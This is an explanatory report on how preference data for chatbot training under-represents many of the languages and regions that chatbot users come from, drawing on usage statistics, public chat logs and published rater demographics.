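# Language and regional gaps between chatbot users and the people whose preferences train chatbots

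## How human preferences enter a chatbot, and where language matters

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Developers then train it on instruction data, which pair each prompt with one good answer, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers train the model towards the kind of answer those people chose.

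The people who make these judgements, called the rater pool, are far fewer than the chatbot's users, and in the cases developers have documented, they worked mostly in English. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users on ChatGPT's individual plans write mainly in another language. How much this mismatch matters depends on how each judgement is used to train the chatbot.

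### One judgement, step by step

Suppose a woman in Lucknow asks a chatbot, in Hindi, how to word a message to a landlord who has kept her deposit. Her question can influence a chatbot's training only if a developer collects it. The multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, took its prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered before April 2023. That collection excludes people who started using ChatGPT later or never shared a conversation. The sampled prompts covered 13 languages besides English, from Chinese (30.2% of the multilingual part) to Indonesian (2.1%). Hindi was not among them, so her question would not have been included.

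If the prompt gets through, models write the answers. Wang and colleagues had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer each prompt. Raters judge the answers against each other, which matters in languages that models write badly. If both Hindi answers are stilted, the rater still picks one, and it goes into the data as an example to imitate. NVIDIA's raters could also mark that neither answer was valid, and the team dropped every sample that even one rater marked this way. That protects quality, but the filter will tend to remove the most samples from the languages in which the models are weakest.

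Three to five people then independently rated each NVIDIA pair on a six-step scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most and discarded the sample if even those lay far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. This step could also remove questions on which raters from two countries honestly differ. Each remaining sample is a piece of preference data, which *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) describes as a triple of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

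Raters do not always speak the language they are judging. NVIDIA required its multilingual raters to be fluent, but contractors in an earlier OpenAI project sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they did not speak, according to a footnote in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). A rater who works that way can probably tell whether an answer is on topic, but can hardly tell whether the Hindi is polite. Requiring raters to write in English also narrows the pool. Wang and colleagues asked raters to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, which excludes anyone who reads Korean perfectly but writes no English.

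Raters can read a language without knowing the place where it is spoken. For *MENLO*, a Meta project covering 47 language varieties, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) had raters score fluency separately from "localized tone" and "localized factuality". One prompt asks how to request a second helping politely at a friend's family gathering in a named country. A response can be grammatically flawless and still not be polite there. The team recruited raters from the regions where people speak each variety.

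### How judgements become scores

A developer cannot pay someone to read every answer that a chatbot writes during training. The usual substitute is a reward model: a second model, trained on the preference data, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_preferred) − r(x, y_rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, y_preferred is the answer the rater chose, and y_rejected is the one the rater passed over. r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and log is the natural logarithm. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) turns the difference d between two scores into a number between 0 and 1. In this formula, that number is the probability the reward model assigns to the rater's choice. Ouyang and colleagues used the formula for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

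If the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, the probability σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the difference is −1, the probability is 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, and the adjustment is weighted by one minus the probability, so the weight is 0.73 for the wrong ordering and 0.27 for the right one.

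Raters can compare more than two answers at a time. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. They averaged the loss for each prompt over those pairs.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in a pair. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer to a Hindi prompt would not change the loss. The formula therefore does not put Hindi and English scores on a common scale. If the data contain no Hindi pairs, the reward model has to extrapolate from what it learned about Hindi in pretraining and from pairs in other languages, an effect that researchers call cross-lingual transfer.

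That extrapolation can work, but there are signs that it is less reliable in some languages. In *MM-Eval*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) had automated evaluators score the same reading tests in 122 languages, once intact and once with the passages, questions and answer options shuffled into nonsense. The scores for the intact and shuffled versions tended to be closer together in languages with less text on the web. One evaluator gave an intact test 5 points in English and 1 point in Malayalam. In the formula, shrinking the score difference from 1 to 0.1 lowers the probability from 73% to 52%, close to chance. Reward models are usually tested on pairwise accuracy, which measures how often the preferred answer gets the higher score and is 50% for guessing.

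In the last step, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much. No rater reads these answers. Where the reward model barely distinguishes good Hindi from bad, this step can do little to improve the chatbot's Hindi, and where it scores bad Hindi above good, the training makes the chatbot's Hindi worse. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, but they still need a source of pairs.

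Some pipelines now collect preference ratings from an LLM judge, a general language model that developers prompt to rate or compare answers, instead of from people. Wang and colleagues point to two English-only datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced human raters. They object that GPT-4's accuracy limits the quality of such data and that GPT-4 favours its own answers. Like a human rater, an LLM judge also needs knowledge of the language and the place. On the MENLO data, LLM judges without extra training fell short of the human raters, while one that Whitehouse and colleagues trained on the human ratings roughly matched them. A judge can therefore save a great deal of human labour in a new language, though training this one first required human judgements in all 47 language varieties.

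### High-resource and low-resource languages

Researchers call a language high-resource if there is much digital text to train on, and low-resource if there is little. The cutoffs are conventions. Son and colleagues classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They count a share above 1% as high-resource, above 0.1% as medium, and anything else as low. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes by their number of Wikipedia pages and of labelled datasets in two research catalogues. The top class contains seven languages, with 2.5 billion speakers in total. The bottom class contains 2,191 languages, 88% of those sorted, with about a billion speakers in total.

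Millions of people speak Quechua, yet researchers still treat it as low-resource, so speaker numbers are a poor guide to which languages get that label. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers that use the term, found no agreed definition. Besides data, the papers cited politics and money, the supply of linguists and devices, and whether speakers had any say in what researchers built.

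A language can have plenty of text but little preference data, and this is the main point for understanding the mismatch between users and raters. Joshi and colleagues put Hungarian in their second-highest class for language resources and Indonesian one class below it, yet NVIDIA's dataset has preference judgements in Indonesian and none in Hungarian. A chatbot that does badly in a low-resource language may have seen too little text in pretraining or too few judgements afterwards, and you cannot tell which from its test score alone. Languages with plenty of text but few judgements, such as Hungarian, allow a cleaner test of how much the lack of judgements matters.

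### Language gaps and regional gaps

The lack of Hindi judgements in NVIDIA's data is a language gap. A regional gap is harder to spot. For example, a dataset could contain a hundred thousand English judgements, none of them by anyone in Nigeria. Nigerians who write to the chatbot in English would seem well covered if coverage were measured only by language, but no rater would have been in a position to judge whether the preferred answers suit a Lagos office or a Nigerian wedding.

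Some research teams now consider region and language when recruiting raters. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) used raters in India and Nigeria to compare stories, because both countries have many fluent English speakers but differ in cultural outlook. Under the rater guidelines in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026), each file belongs to one country or region, and only people from there may work on it. The guidelines also call for a good understanding of English, so closing a regional gap can still leave a narrow pool of raters.

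Chatbots can also favor one region within a country. When test questions about customs in India named no region, the models tested in *Common to Whom?* (2026) picked the Central Indian answer 24.7% to 28.8% of the time, compared with about 20% if answers were spread evenly over five regions. The paper attributes this to the prominence of Hindi on the Indian web and in film. That explanation concerns pretraining text, so a regional skew alone does not prove that raters from other regions were missing.

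A language label also doesn't show which region a prompt is about or which variety of the language it uses. In the preference data behind *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026), 13.1% of the prompts on regional knowledge were in a non-local language. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models given a prompt in African American Language tended to score a reply in mainstream English above one in African American Language, though a tally by language would count both replies as English.

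### Users, conversations, turns and tokens

One way to measure the mismatch is to divide a language's share of chatbot traffic by its share of the preference data. A coverage ratio above 1 means the language is underrepresented in that data. The share of traffic, however, depends on the unit used to count it.

In an invented example, two users write in Hindi and have one conversation each, of five turns (a turn is one message and its reply). A third user writes in English and has three conversations of two turns. Every turn carries the same amount of content, worth 100 tokens in English. The number of tokens in the Hindi turns then depends on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) found that a Hindi translation of English news takes 1.61 times as many tokens as the original with OpenAI's tokenizer, and 4.56 times as many with that of Qwen3,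 a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Unit | English | Hindi | Hindi share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Conversations | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Turns | 6 | 10 | 62.5% |
| Tokens, OpenAI's tokenizer | 600 | 1,610 | 73% |
| Tokens, Qwen3's tokenizer | 600 | 4,560 | 88% |

If half of the preference data were in Hindi, the coverage ratio would be 1.33 by users and 0.8 by conversations, so Hindi would have too much data relative to its share of users but too little relative to its share of conversations.

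In real chat logs, a language's share also depends on whether turns or conversations are counted, though the difference is smaller. WildChat is a public set of about a million logged conversations that users had with ChatGPT models and agreed to release. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, report that English makes up 52.94% of its turns. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, count 478,498 English conversations out of 1,039,785, or 46%, so English has a majority of the turns but not of the conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a similar collection, reports languages by conversation, so its figures can't be compared directly with WildChat's shares by turn.

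OpenAI counts users and assigns each one the most common language in their messages. It counts someone who writes 40% of their messages in English, 35% in Hindi and 25% in Tamil as an English user, although 60% of the messages are in other languages. Preference data have a similar counting problem on a smaller scale, since a prompt with nine ranked answers yields six times as many comparisons as a prompt with four.

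## Which languages people use with chatbots

Most ChatGPT users now write in languages other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, according to OpenAI's figures for June 2026. English's share was lower still in Google's data for April 2026, at about a third of conversations. But in three public logs that outside researchers use, English makes up between 53% and 92% of turns. This is partly because the logs are older, and partly because each one attracted a particular kind of user.

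### What the companies report

OpenAI's count covers adults on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans who sent a message in the seven days before the month began. It leaves out anyone who uses ChatGPT only through an employer or a school. Signals, the programme that produces these statistics, also excludes people who have told OpenAI not to train on their data. It adds random noise and drops small groups to protect privacy (OpenAI, 2026).

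OpenAI uses two rules to assign users a language. To calculate each language's share of users, it uses each person's most recent language profile. To measure growth over time, it uses the language in which a person wrote the most messages. Someone who switched from English to Portuguese last month might count as a Portuguese user under the first rule and an English user under the second.

Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increase in their share since July 2023. That measure favours languages that started with a very small share. A hypothetical language that rises from 0.01% of users to 0.1% has grown tenfold, while one that rises from 8% to 12% has grown by only half, despite gaining over forty times as many percentage points. A million users is also less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's total, which was more than a billion by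 August, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

Growth by country shows a similar pattern. In relative terms, ChatGPT use grew fastest in Africa and Asia. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Japan, Mexico and Tanzania rose furthest in the ranking by messages per person in the first quarter of 2026. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest in the second quarter. English is not the main language in any of these countries. However, a small country can climb many places in the ranking without adding much to the total number of messages. OpenAI's newest release, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September but sorts messages by topic, country, age and first name, so the June figures remain the latest on language.

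*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) reports the languages people used in the Gemini app and AI Mode (a chatbot inside Google's search engine), based on a sample of 14.7 million interactions between 6 and 19 April 2026. English accounted for just above a third of conversations, Spanish for 12%, Arabic for just under 7% and Portuguese for just under 6%. Turkish and Korean followed at about 4% each. The team found 143 languages, which is a minimum because its privacy filter discards any cluster of conversations with fewer than ten users.

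The same three languages follow English at both companies, which makes the ranking fairly trustworthy. The shares are harder to compare because OpenAI counts people and Google counts conversations, and because people may open AI Mode for quick questions they would once have typed into ordinary search. Google's shares also depend on where its products are popular. Iscenko and colleagues correct for this when they compare countries, but not when they compare languages.

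People in mainland China are largely missing from both counts. OpenAI does not operate there, and Google offers the Gemini app there only through its business software. As a result, neither company's figures are a good guide to how many people use chatbots in Chinese.

The other large gap is business use, because Google's language figures leave out the API, which companies use to build Gemini into their own software. API use is even more concentrated in rich countries than chatbot use, and the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia are all in the top fifth for API use per person. English may therefore have a larger share of all AI use than of consumer chats. This is uncertain because Google locates an API request by the server that sends it, and a server in the United States may be handling a chatbot for customers in Mexico.

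A regional average can hide large differences between neighbouring countries. Chadha and Saini (2026) report in *How Gemini is speaking the language of Southeast Asia* that people in six Southeast Asian countries write nearly 70% of their Gemini prompts in native languages. The figure is 89% in Vietnam, 87% in Thailand and 84% in Indonesia. But in the Philippines, 90% of prompts are in English, according to Google's *Hi Southeast Asia, how can I help?*. Most Malaysian users also write in English, although Google found that the share of requests in Malay more than doubled between early 2025 and early 2026. A count by language alone would make Filipinos and Nigerians who write in English look well covered.

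In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's use of its chatbot, Claude, with the country's working-age population. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what would be expected from its population, while Indonesia's was 0.36 times, India's 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. These figures don't show which languages people used, since an Indian user may be writing in English, Hindi or Tamil.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained a single human prompt. Measuring language use by counting prompts would therefore give the chat user's language 13 times the weight for the same article. As more people hand whole tasks to agents, prompt counts will become a worse measure of how much work people do in each language.

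### Three public logs and who is in them

The companies publish totals and keep the conversations. Researchers who want to read what people wrote have to use public logs, most of which date from 2023 and 2024. Zhao and colleagues, who built WildChat, compared its languages with those of two other logs, turn by turn:

| Language | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.94% | 78.00% | 92.35% |
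| Chinese | 13.38% | 2.46% | 0.19% |
| Russian | 11.61% | 2.77% | 0.00% |
| Spanish | 2.66% | 2.38% | 0.31% |
| French | 3.42% | 1.52% | 1.92% |
| German | 1.30% | 1.54% | 0.32% |
| Other | 14.69% | 11.34% | 4.91% |

WildChat's conversations came from two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One ran on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. From April 2023 to the end of April 2024, anyone who consented could use them free and without an account. This was most useful to people who could not easily reach ChatGPT. Judging by IP addresses, 21.60% of users were in the United States, 15.55% in Russia, 10.02% in China and 4.62% in Hong Kong. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in the last three, which together accounted for 30% of users.

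This is probably why Chinese and Russian rank second and third in WildChat. The dataset includes people whom OpenAI's own statistics exclude, but largely lacks many of the people those statistics cover. Its country table has nine entries, ending with Canada at 1.89%, and none is in Latin America, Africa or South Asia. Spanish, the leading non-English language on ChatGPT in 2026, accounts for 2.66% of WildChat's turns.

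A free and anonymous service also attracts some very persistent users. Zhao and colleagues searched for well-known jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a chatbot to break its safety rules, and found one of them 3,903 times from only 211 users. Any count of turns or conversations gives such users a lot of weight, whichever language they write in.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* contains conversations held between April and August 2023 on a website where visitors could chat with 25 models or compare two side by side. The team that ran the site describes most visitors as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models, a group that probably included a larger share of English speakers than the general public. The site required no registration, and the team suspects that scripts produced some of the repeated conversations.

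Some users may have avoided other languages because the models handled them poorly. Almost half of the conversations (490,712) were with Vicuna-13B, which its developers had trained on ShareGPT. Since more than 90% of ShareGPT is in English, a visitor who began in Thai may well have received a poor answer and either switched to English or left. If so, the 78% share of English in this log partly reflects the dominance of English in ShareGPT.

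The table also counts Portuguese turns under "Other", although Portuguese is the second most common language in LMSYS-Chat-1M by number of conversations, after English and ahead of Russian, Chinese and Spanish.

ShareGPT consists of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. People share what they expect others to enjoy reading, which favours English, and they are unlikely to post a conversation about a rent dispute or a rash. But that hardly explains why a log of 94,145 conversations would contain practically no Russian, or ten times as much French as Chinese. Someone may have filtered out text in non-Latin scripts before Zhao and colleagues obtained their copy, since Chinese was the most common non-English language in the prompts that NVIDIA's team took from ShareGPT. Different copies of ShareGPT probably contain different mixes of languages, and the 92.35% figure describes only one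 copy.

The newer *ShareChat* (2025) gathers shared conversations from five chatbot platforms. English accounts for 61.8% of them, Japanese for 18.0%, and every other language for less than 3%. The paper describes this as more balanced than earlier datasets, but English has a larger share here than in WildChat, whether one counts WildChat's turns or its conversations. It is more likely that Japanese users are unusually willing to publish their chats, or to publish them where the researchers looked, than that they produce almost a fifth of the world's chatbot traffic, since Japanese is not among the top four languages in Google's figures.

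Comparing these logs by date does not show whether the share of English is declining. That share differs by 25 percentage points between WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, even though their collection periods overlapped for most of the spring and summer of 2023. The logs are useful because they contain the text of real prompts in dozens of languages, which the companies do not release. The companies' figures are much better estimates of how much people use each language.

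### Why one log has both 154 languages and 65

The LMSYS-Chat-1M paper reports 154 languages in its log, but Zhao and colleagues report 65 in the same log. The LMSYS team used a language detector called Polyglot to tag each conversation, and states no minimum number of conversations for a language to count. Zhao and colleagues ran a different detector, lingua-py, on each turn and counted only languages that appeared in more than 100 user prompts. They describe that threshold for their own log, where it yields 68 languages, and presumably applied it to the other logs.

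The threshold matters because language detectors make mistakes, especially with short messages, names and computer code. A detector that gets one conversation in a thousand wrong would make a thousand errors in a million conversations, enough to put ten conversations into each of a hundred languages that nobody used. A count without a minimum would include these languages, while a minimum of 100 prompts would remove most of them, along with real languages that only a few visitors wrote in. The two teams' counts for the volunteer dataset OpenAssistant differ in the same direction, 35 languages against 11, although the two versions are not the same size.

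The number of languages in a chatbot log is a poor measure of its coverage. A log with hundreds of thousands of conversations in English and only ten in each of 150 other languages is of little use for studying any of the 150. Google's count of 143 languages is more meaningful than the 154 in LMSYS-Chat-1M because Google's privacy filter required groups of at least ten users.

### English in place of a local language

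All these statistics record the language people wrote in, which may differ from the one they would have preferred. The best evidence on that difference comes from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) studied 686,722 conversations by 54,841 users between April and September 2024.

The researchers randomly sampled up to 250 users from each country and took up to 20 conversations from each user. To study people who kept coming back, they dropped anyone with fewer than five conversations. They also dropped countries with fewer than 50 users, which left 227 countries and territories. They then used a language detector to label each conversation and determined which language each person used most.

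The researchers also compared, for each country, the share of Copilot users who wrote mostly in English with the estimated share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, the share of users was generally lower, so many people who could have used English wrote in another language. In Asia, Oceania and Africa, the share of users was generally higher.

The researchers also checked whether people used a language more when models were better at it. They measured quality by averaging 15 models' scores on MMLU-ProX, a test of exam-style questions in 29 languages. Up to a score of about 65, use of a language was low and did not rise with the score, usually staying below a hundredth of the use of English. Even Arabic was in this group. Above 65, use generally rose with the score. The 12 languages of Europe and the Americas averaged 64.6, the 12 of Asia and Oceania 58.1, and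 the five African languages 41.3. African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

Daepp and Slaughter stress that the study is descriptive. People may be trying their own language, finding the answers poor and switching to English, but the results could also have other causes.

One explanation is that Copilot users are not typical of their countries. In a country where a fifth of the population knows English, nearly all the people with laptops, good internet connections and university places may know it. They could write in English out of habit, without having tried another language with the chatbot. The comparison is between users and the whole population, so it cannot separate people who switched to English from people who would have used it anyway.

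Homework may be another reason people use English with chatbots. In two-thirds of the countries, most users used Copilot mainly for schooling, and this was more common in poorer countries. Many schools and universities in Africa and South Asia teach in English. A student in Nairobi who pastes in an English assignment is using the language of the course, and might still do so if the chatbot's Swahili improved.

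The sampling also exaggerates the flat part of the curve. The sample averages 242 users per country, close to the maximum of 250, so India counts for about as much as Malta. If English was the main language of half the users, it had about 27,000. A language spoken in only one country could have little more than 250, which would be less than a hundredth of the English total, however good the model is. Languages spoken in many countries, such as Spanish and French, can exceed this limit, and they also tend to have high benchmark scores. The threshold at 65 may therefore result partly from the design of the sample. This explanation fits Arabic less well, because people speak it in about twenty countries.

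Languages with higher benchmark scores also tend to have more text on the web and richer speakers, among other differences. Any of these could raise a language's use even if users didn't notice how well the model writes it. The figure of 65 is best read as a rough description of the models and users of 2024, and use of a language won't necessarily rise sharply once its score passes that mark.

### Demand that traffic does not show

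Even so, some people probably avoid using chatbots in their own language because the answers are bad. Some of them switch to English, others use the chatbot less, and others never start. Traffic data counts the conversations of those who switch as English and doesn't include people who never start. A language's share of conversations therefore probably understates how much its speakers would use it with chatbots if the models handled it well.

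Misra and colleagues (2025), cited by Daepp and Slaughter, found that AI adoption was 20% lower than expected in countries where low-resource languages predominate, after allowing for differences in demographics, wealth and internet access. Iscenko and colleagues found that searches about AI make up an especially large share of Google searches in India, Bangladesh, Nepal, Kenya and Ethiopia. Yet India is in the second-lowest fifth of countries for chatbot use per person, and much of Sub-Saharan Africa is in the lowest two fifths. Limited internet access explains part of this gap. When the researchers counted conversations per internet user instead of per inhabitant, Sub-Saharan Africa's figure nearly tripled, though it still lagged behind other regions. Language, the cost of mobile data or a lack of suitable uses may explain some of the rest.

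Google's data also seem to contradict the idea that people turn to English for better answers. If they did, you would expect them to do it most at work, where a bad answer matters more. Iscenko and colleagues found that in countries whose primary language is not English, 14% of work conversations were in English, against 13% of other conversations. They conclude that people do not systematically give up their own languages for demanding professional tasks.

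That comparison can detect people who switch languages for important tasks, but it misses people who have switched permanently and people who have given up on using the AI. The researchers define a country's primary language as the one that people there use most with Google's AI. In the Philippines, 90% of Gemini prompts are in English, so English would count as primary and the comparison would leave the country out. A person who uses English for everything because the answers in their own language are always poor adds equally to the work and leisure figures.

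However, the researchers also found that, after adjusting for the type of activity, English conversations in countries with another primary language had 9% to 12% more turns and 18% to 20% more tokens. The study doesn't establish why. People may need more attempts to make themselves understood in a second language, or they may save their harder questions for English after all, with the division into work and leisure too coarse to show it.

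Changes since 2024 give some support to the idea of hidden demand. In the Copilot sample, people used Arabic less than a hundredth as often as English. In Google's data from April 2026, they used it about a fifth as often, and Arabic is among the top three non-English languages on ChatGPT. Models improved greatly in the meantime, so the difference is roughly what one would expect if poor answers had been holding Arabic speakers back. But the figures come from different products and differently built samples, and access to chatbots widened over the same period. The growth of Malay on Gemini is slightly better evidence because the product and country stayed the same, though the mix of Malaysians using Gemini may have changed.

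Daepp and Slaughter suggest that a better test would treat the release of an improved model as a natural experiment. If a new version is much better in Burmese but hardly better in Danish, researchers could check whether Burmese use rises more than Danish use in the following weeks. They could also check whether existing users had switched from English or new people had arrived. Only the companies have the records needed. OpenAI already tracks each language's share of users monthly, so much of the data exists.

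The difference between traffic and demand affects who should rate a chatbot's answers. Suppose 6% of a chatbot's potential users would like to write in Hausa, but most of them use English or stay away, so Hausa makes up only 2% of conversations. A developer who collects 2% of its preference data in Hausa has a seemingly fair coverage ratio of 1, but only a third of the Hausa judgements that demand would justify. If the model remains poor in Hausa, the language's share of conversations will stay near 2%.

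## Who the raters were and which languages they judged

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a detailed account of the people who rated answers for their models. Both companies relied on a few dozen people for most of the work, and almost all of it was in English. NVIDIA's 2025 dataset drew on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, but has four English samples for every one in another language.

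### OpenAI's forty contractors

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies workers to label data. They describe the group as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The published detail on who these people were is thin. OpenAI sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey and got 19 replies. The results cover nationality but not languages:

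| Nationality | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Filipino | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% |
| American | 17% |
| Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan, Zimbabwean | 5% each |

The percentages fit 18 answers to this question, so each 5% is one person. Americans and Filipinos together make up 39%, which doesn't fit the description of respondents as "mostly" from the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers may have counted Bangladesh, which is in South Asia, as part of Southeast Asia. More than half of the respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and the published categories don't include South Asian.

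The raters wrote only a fifth of the prompts used to train the reward model, so they had little influence over the prompts' language. The rest came from customers who tried earlier models on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for testing them. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards the employees' networks.

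The researchers ran a lightweight language classifier, langid.py, on all of the roughly 110,000 prompts, and it labelled about 96% of them as English. They think the true share may be 99% or higher because the classifier makes mistakes, but they don't explain how they arrived at that figure. It is plausible, since many prompts contained little text to classify. A quarter of those for training the reward model were 20 tokens or shorter.

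If 96% of the 110,000 prompts were in English, about 4,400 were in other languages. If 99% were in English, only about 1,100 were not, and the classifier had mislabelled three-quarters of the prompts it marked as non-English. The paper names 36 other languages, including Esperanto and Tibetan, so 1,100 prompts would average about 30 per language. Not all of these prompts got a human judgement, because OpenAI used about 47,000 of the 110,000 only in the reinforcement learning step, where no rater reads the answers.

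Bengali, Filipino and Hindi are not among the 36 languages. Bengali and Filipino are the national languages of the two largest groups in the survey, so OpenAI had hired people who could probably have judged answers in both, but it had them judge answers in English. Contractors were generally told to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise, so using a translation service, as some did, was the exception.

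OpenAI did try to counter an American outlook in some of its instructions. For the final evaluations, it told raters not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the president of the United States. Such instructions help with obvious assumptions, but a rater can't learn from them how a polite refusal sounds in Dhaka.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of the raters it was trained on. They divided the raters into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. It predicted the choices of the raters it had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, so it generalised well from some of these contractors to others. But all five groups had passed the same screening test and judged the same overwhelmingly English material, so the result is weak evidence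 of how well the model would predict the choices of people judging answers in Portuguese or Arabic.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic recruited even more narrowly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers invited only workers in the United States who held the platform's "Masters" qualification. When they began choosing which workers to keep, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. If that share held for all of the project's 162,000 or so comparisons, those 20 made an average of about 6,500 each.

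The researchers restricted raters to the United States after trying MTurk's general and international workers. In a footnote, they say they found the quality considerably lower in spot-checks, but did no systematic study. The spot-checks looked at workers' writing, on the theory that people who write well in English and hold interesting conversations will also judge answers well. A worker in Manila could fail that test and still be an excellent judge of answers in Filipino. The footnote is therefore weak evidence about how well international raters judge answers, and no evidence about how well they would do so in their own languages.

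Anthropic also hired people through Upwork. They made up about half of a core group of around 30, but produced only 15% to 20% of that group's comparisons in a typical week. It is unclear where they lived. The company surveyed 28 members of the core group and 115 other workers about gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability, but does not report their countries or languages. White people made up 68% of the core group respondents and 82% of the others.

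In this project the raters also wrote the prompts. They chatted with a model and picked one of two possible replies at each turn, so the data could not include a language that none of them used. Wang and colleagues describe the released dataset as English only. Even within this fairly uniform pool, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers made the same choice only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

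The raters' backgrounds probably mattered most in the part of the data on harm. Anthropic asked workers to provoke the model into harmful replies and mark the more harmful of two, and let them decide what counted as harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and found prompts on subjects ranging from violent crime to alphabet soup. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the conversations about harm, and "American" more often in those about help. The audit doesn't establish that the raters' nationality caused this pattern, but raters in Jakarta would probably have probed for different things.

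By the time of the audit, researchers had cited Anthropic's dataset over 1,000 times, and developers had used it to train more than 200 models. Any chatbot trained on this data is shaped by the preferences of a small, largely American group, whatever language its users write in.

### What developers have disclosed since

Meta gave more attention to other languages in Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it gathered instruction data in German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai, some of it written by linguists and native speakers. To get better material from these writers, Meta first trained a separate version of the model on data in which 90% of the tokens were multilingual.

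But human work made up only 2.4% of this multilingual instruction data. Another 44.2% came from existing language-processing datasets, 34.6% was translated reasoning data, and 18.8% came from rejection sampling, in which a model generates several answers and a scoring model typically picks the best. If the scoring model was poor at distinguishing good Thai from bad, that weakness could have affected the instruction data too.

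The 2.4% is a share of the multilingual instruction data, so you can't use it to work out what fraction of Meta's preference judgements were in Hindi or Thai. Without the total, you also can't tell whether it amounts to a few thousand examples or a few hundred thousand.

NVIDIA's dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, has the clearest breakdown. Of its 40,476 samples, 8,063 (19.9%) are in 13 languages other than English. Of the eight earlier general-purpose preference datasets that Wang and colleagues compare it with, only the volunteer-built Open Assistant was multilingual. NVIDIA hired Scale AI to find raters for the three English parts (general questions, science and code) and Translated, a translation company, to find raters for the multilingual part.

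The countries with the most raters differ a great deal between the parts:

| Part of the dataset | Largest shares of raters by location |
|---|---|
| General | United States 57.3%, United Kingdom 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science | United States 58.9%, United Kingdom 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Code | United States 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Multilingual | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

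The general part is an example of a regional gap. Three countries supplied 85% of its raters, while India supplied 2.8%, the Philippines 3.2% and South Africa 0.1%. None were in Nigeria or Kenya. These figures are shares of people, and a few busy raters in one country could have made many more judgements than their share suggests.

About a quarter of the code raters were in Arabic-speaking countries and territories, mostly Egypt, and a fifth were in India, yet the dataset contains no Arabic or Hindi samples.

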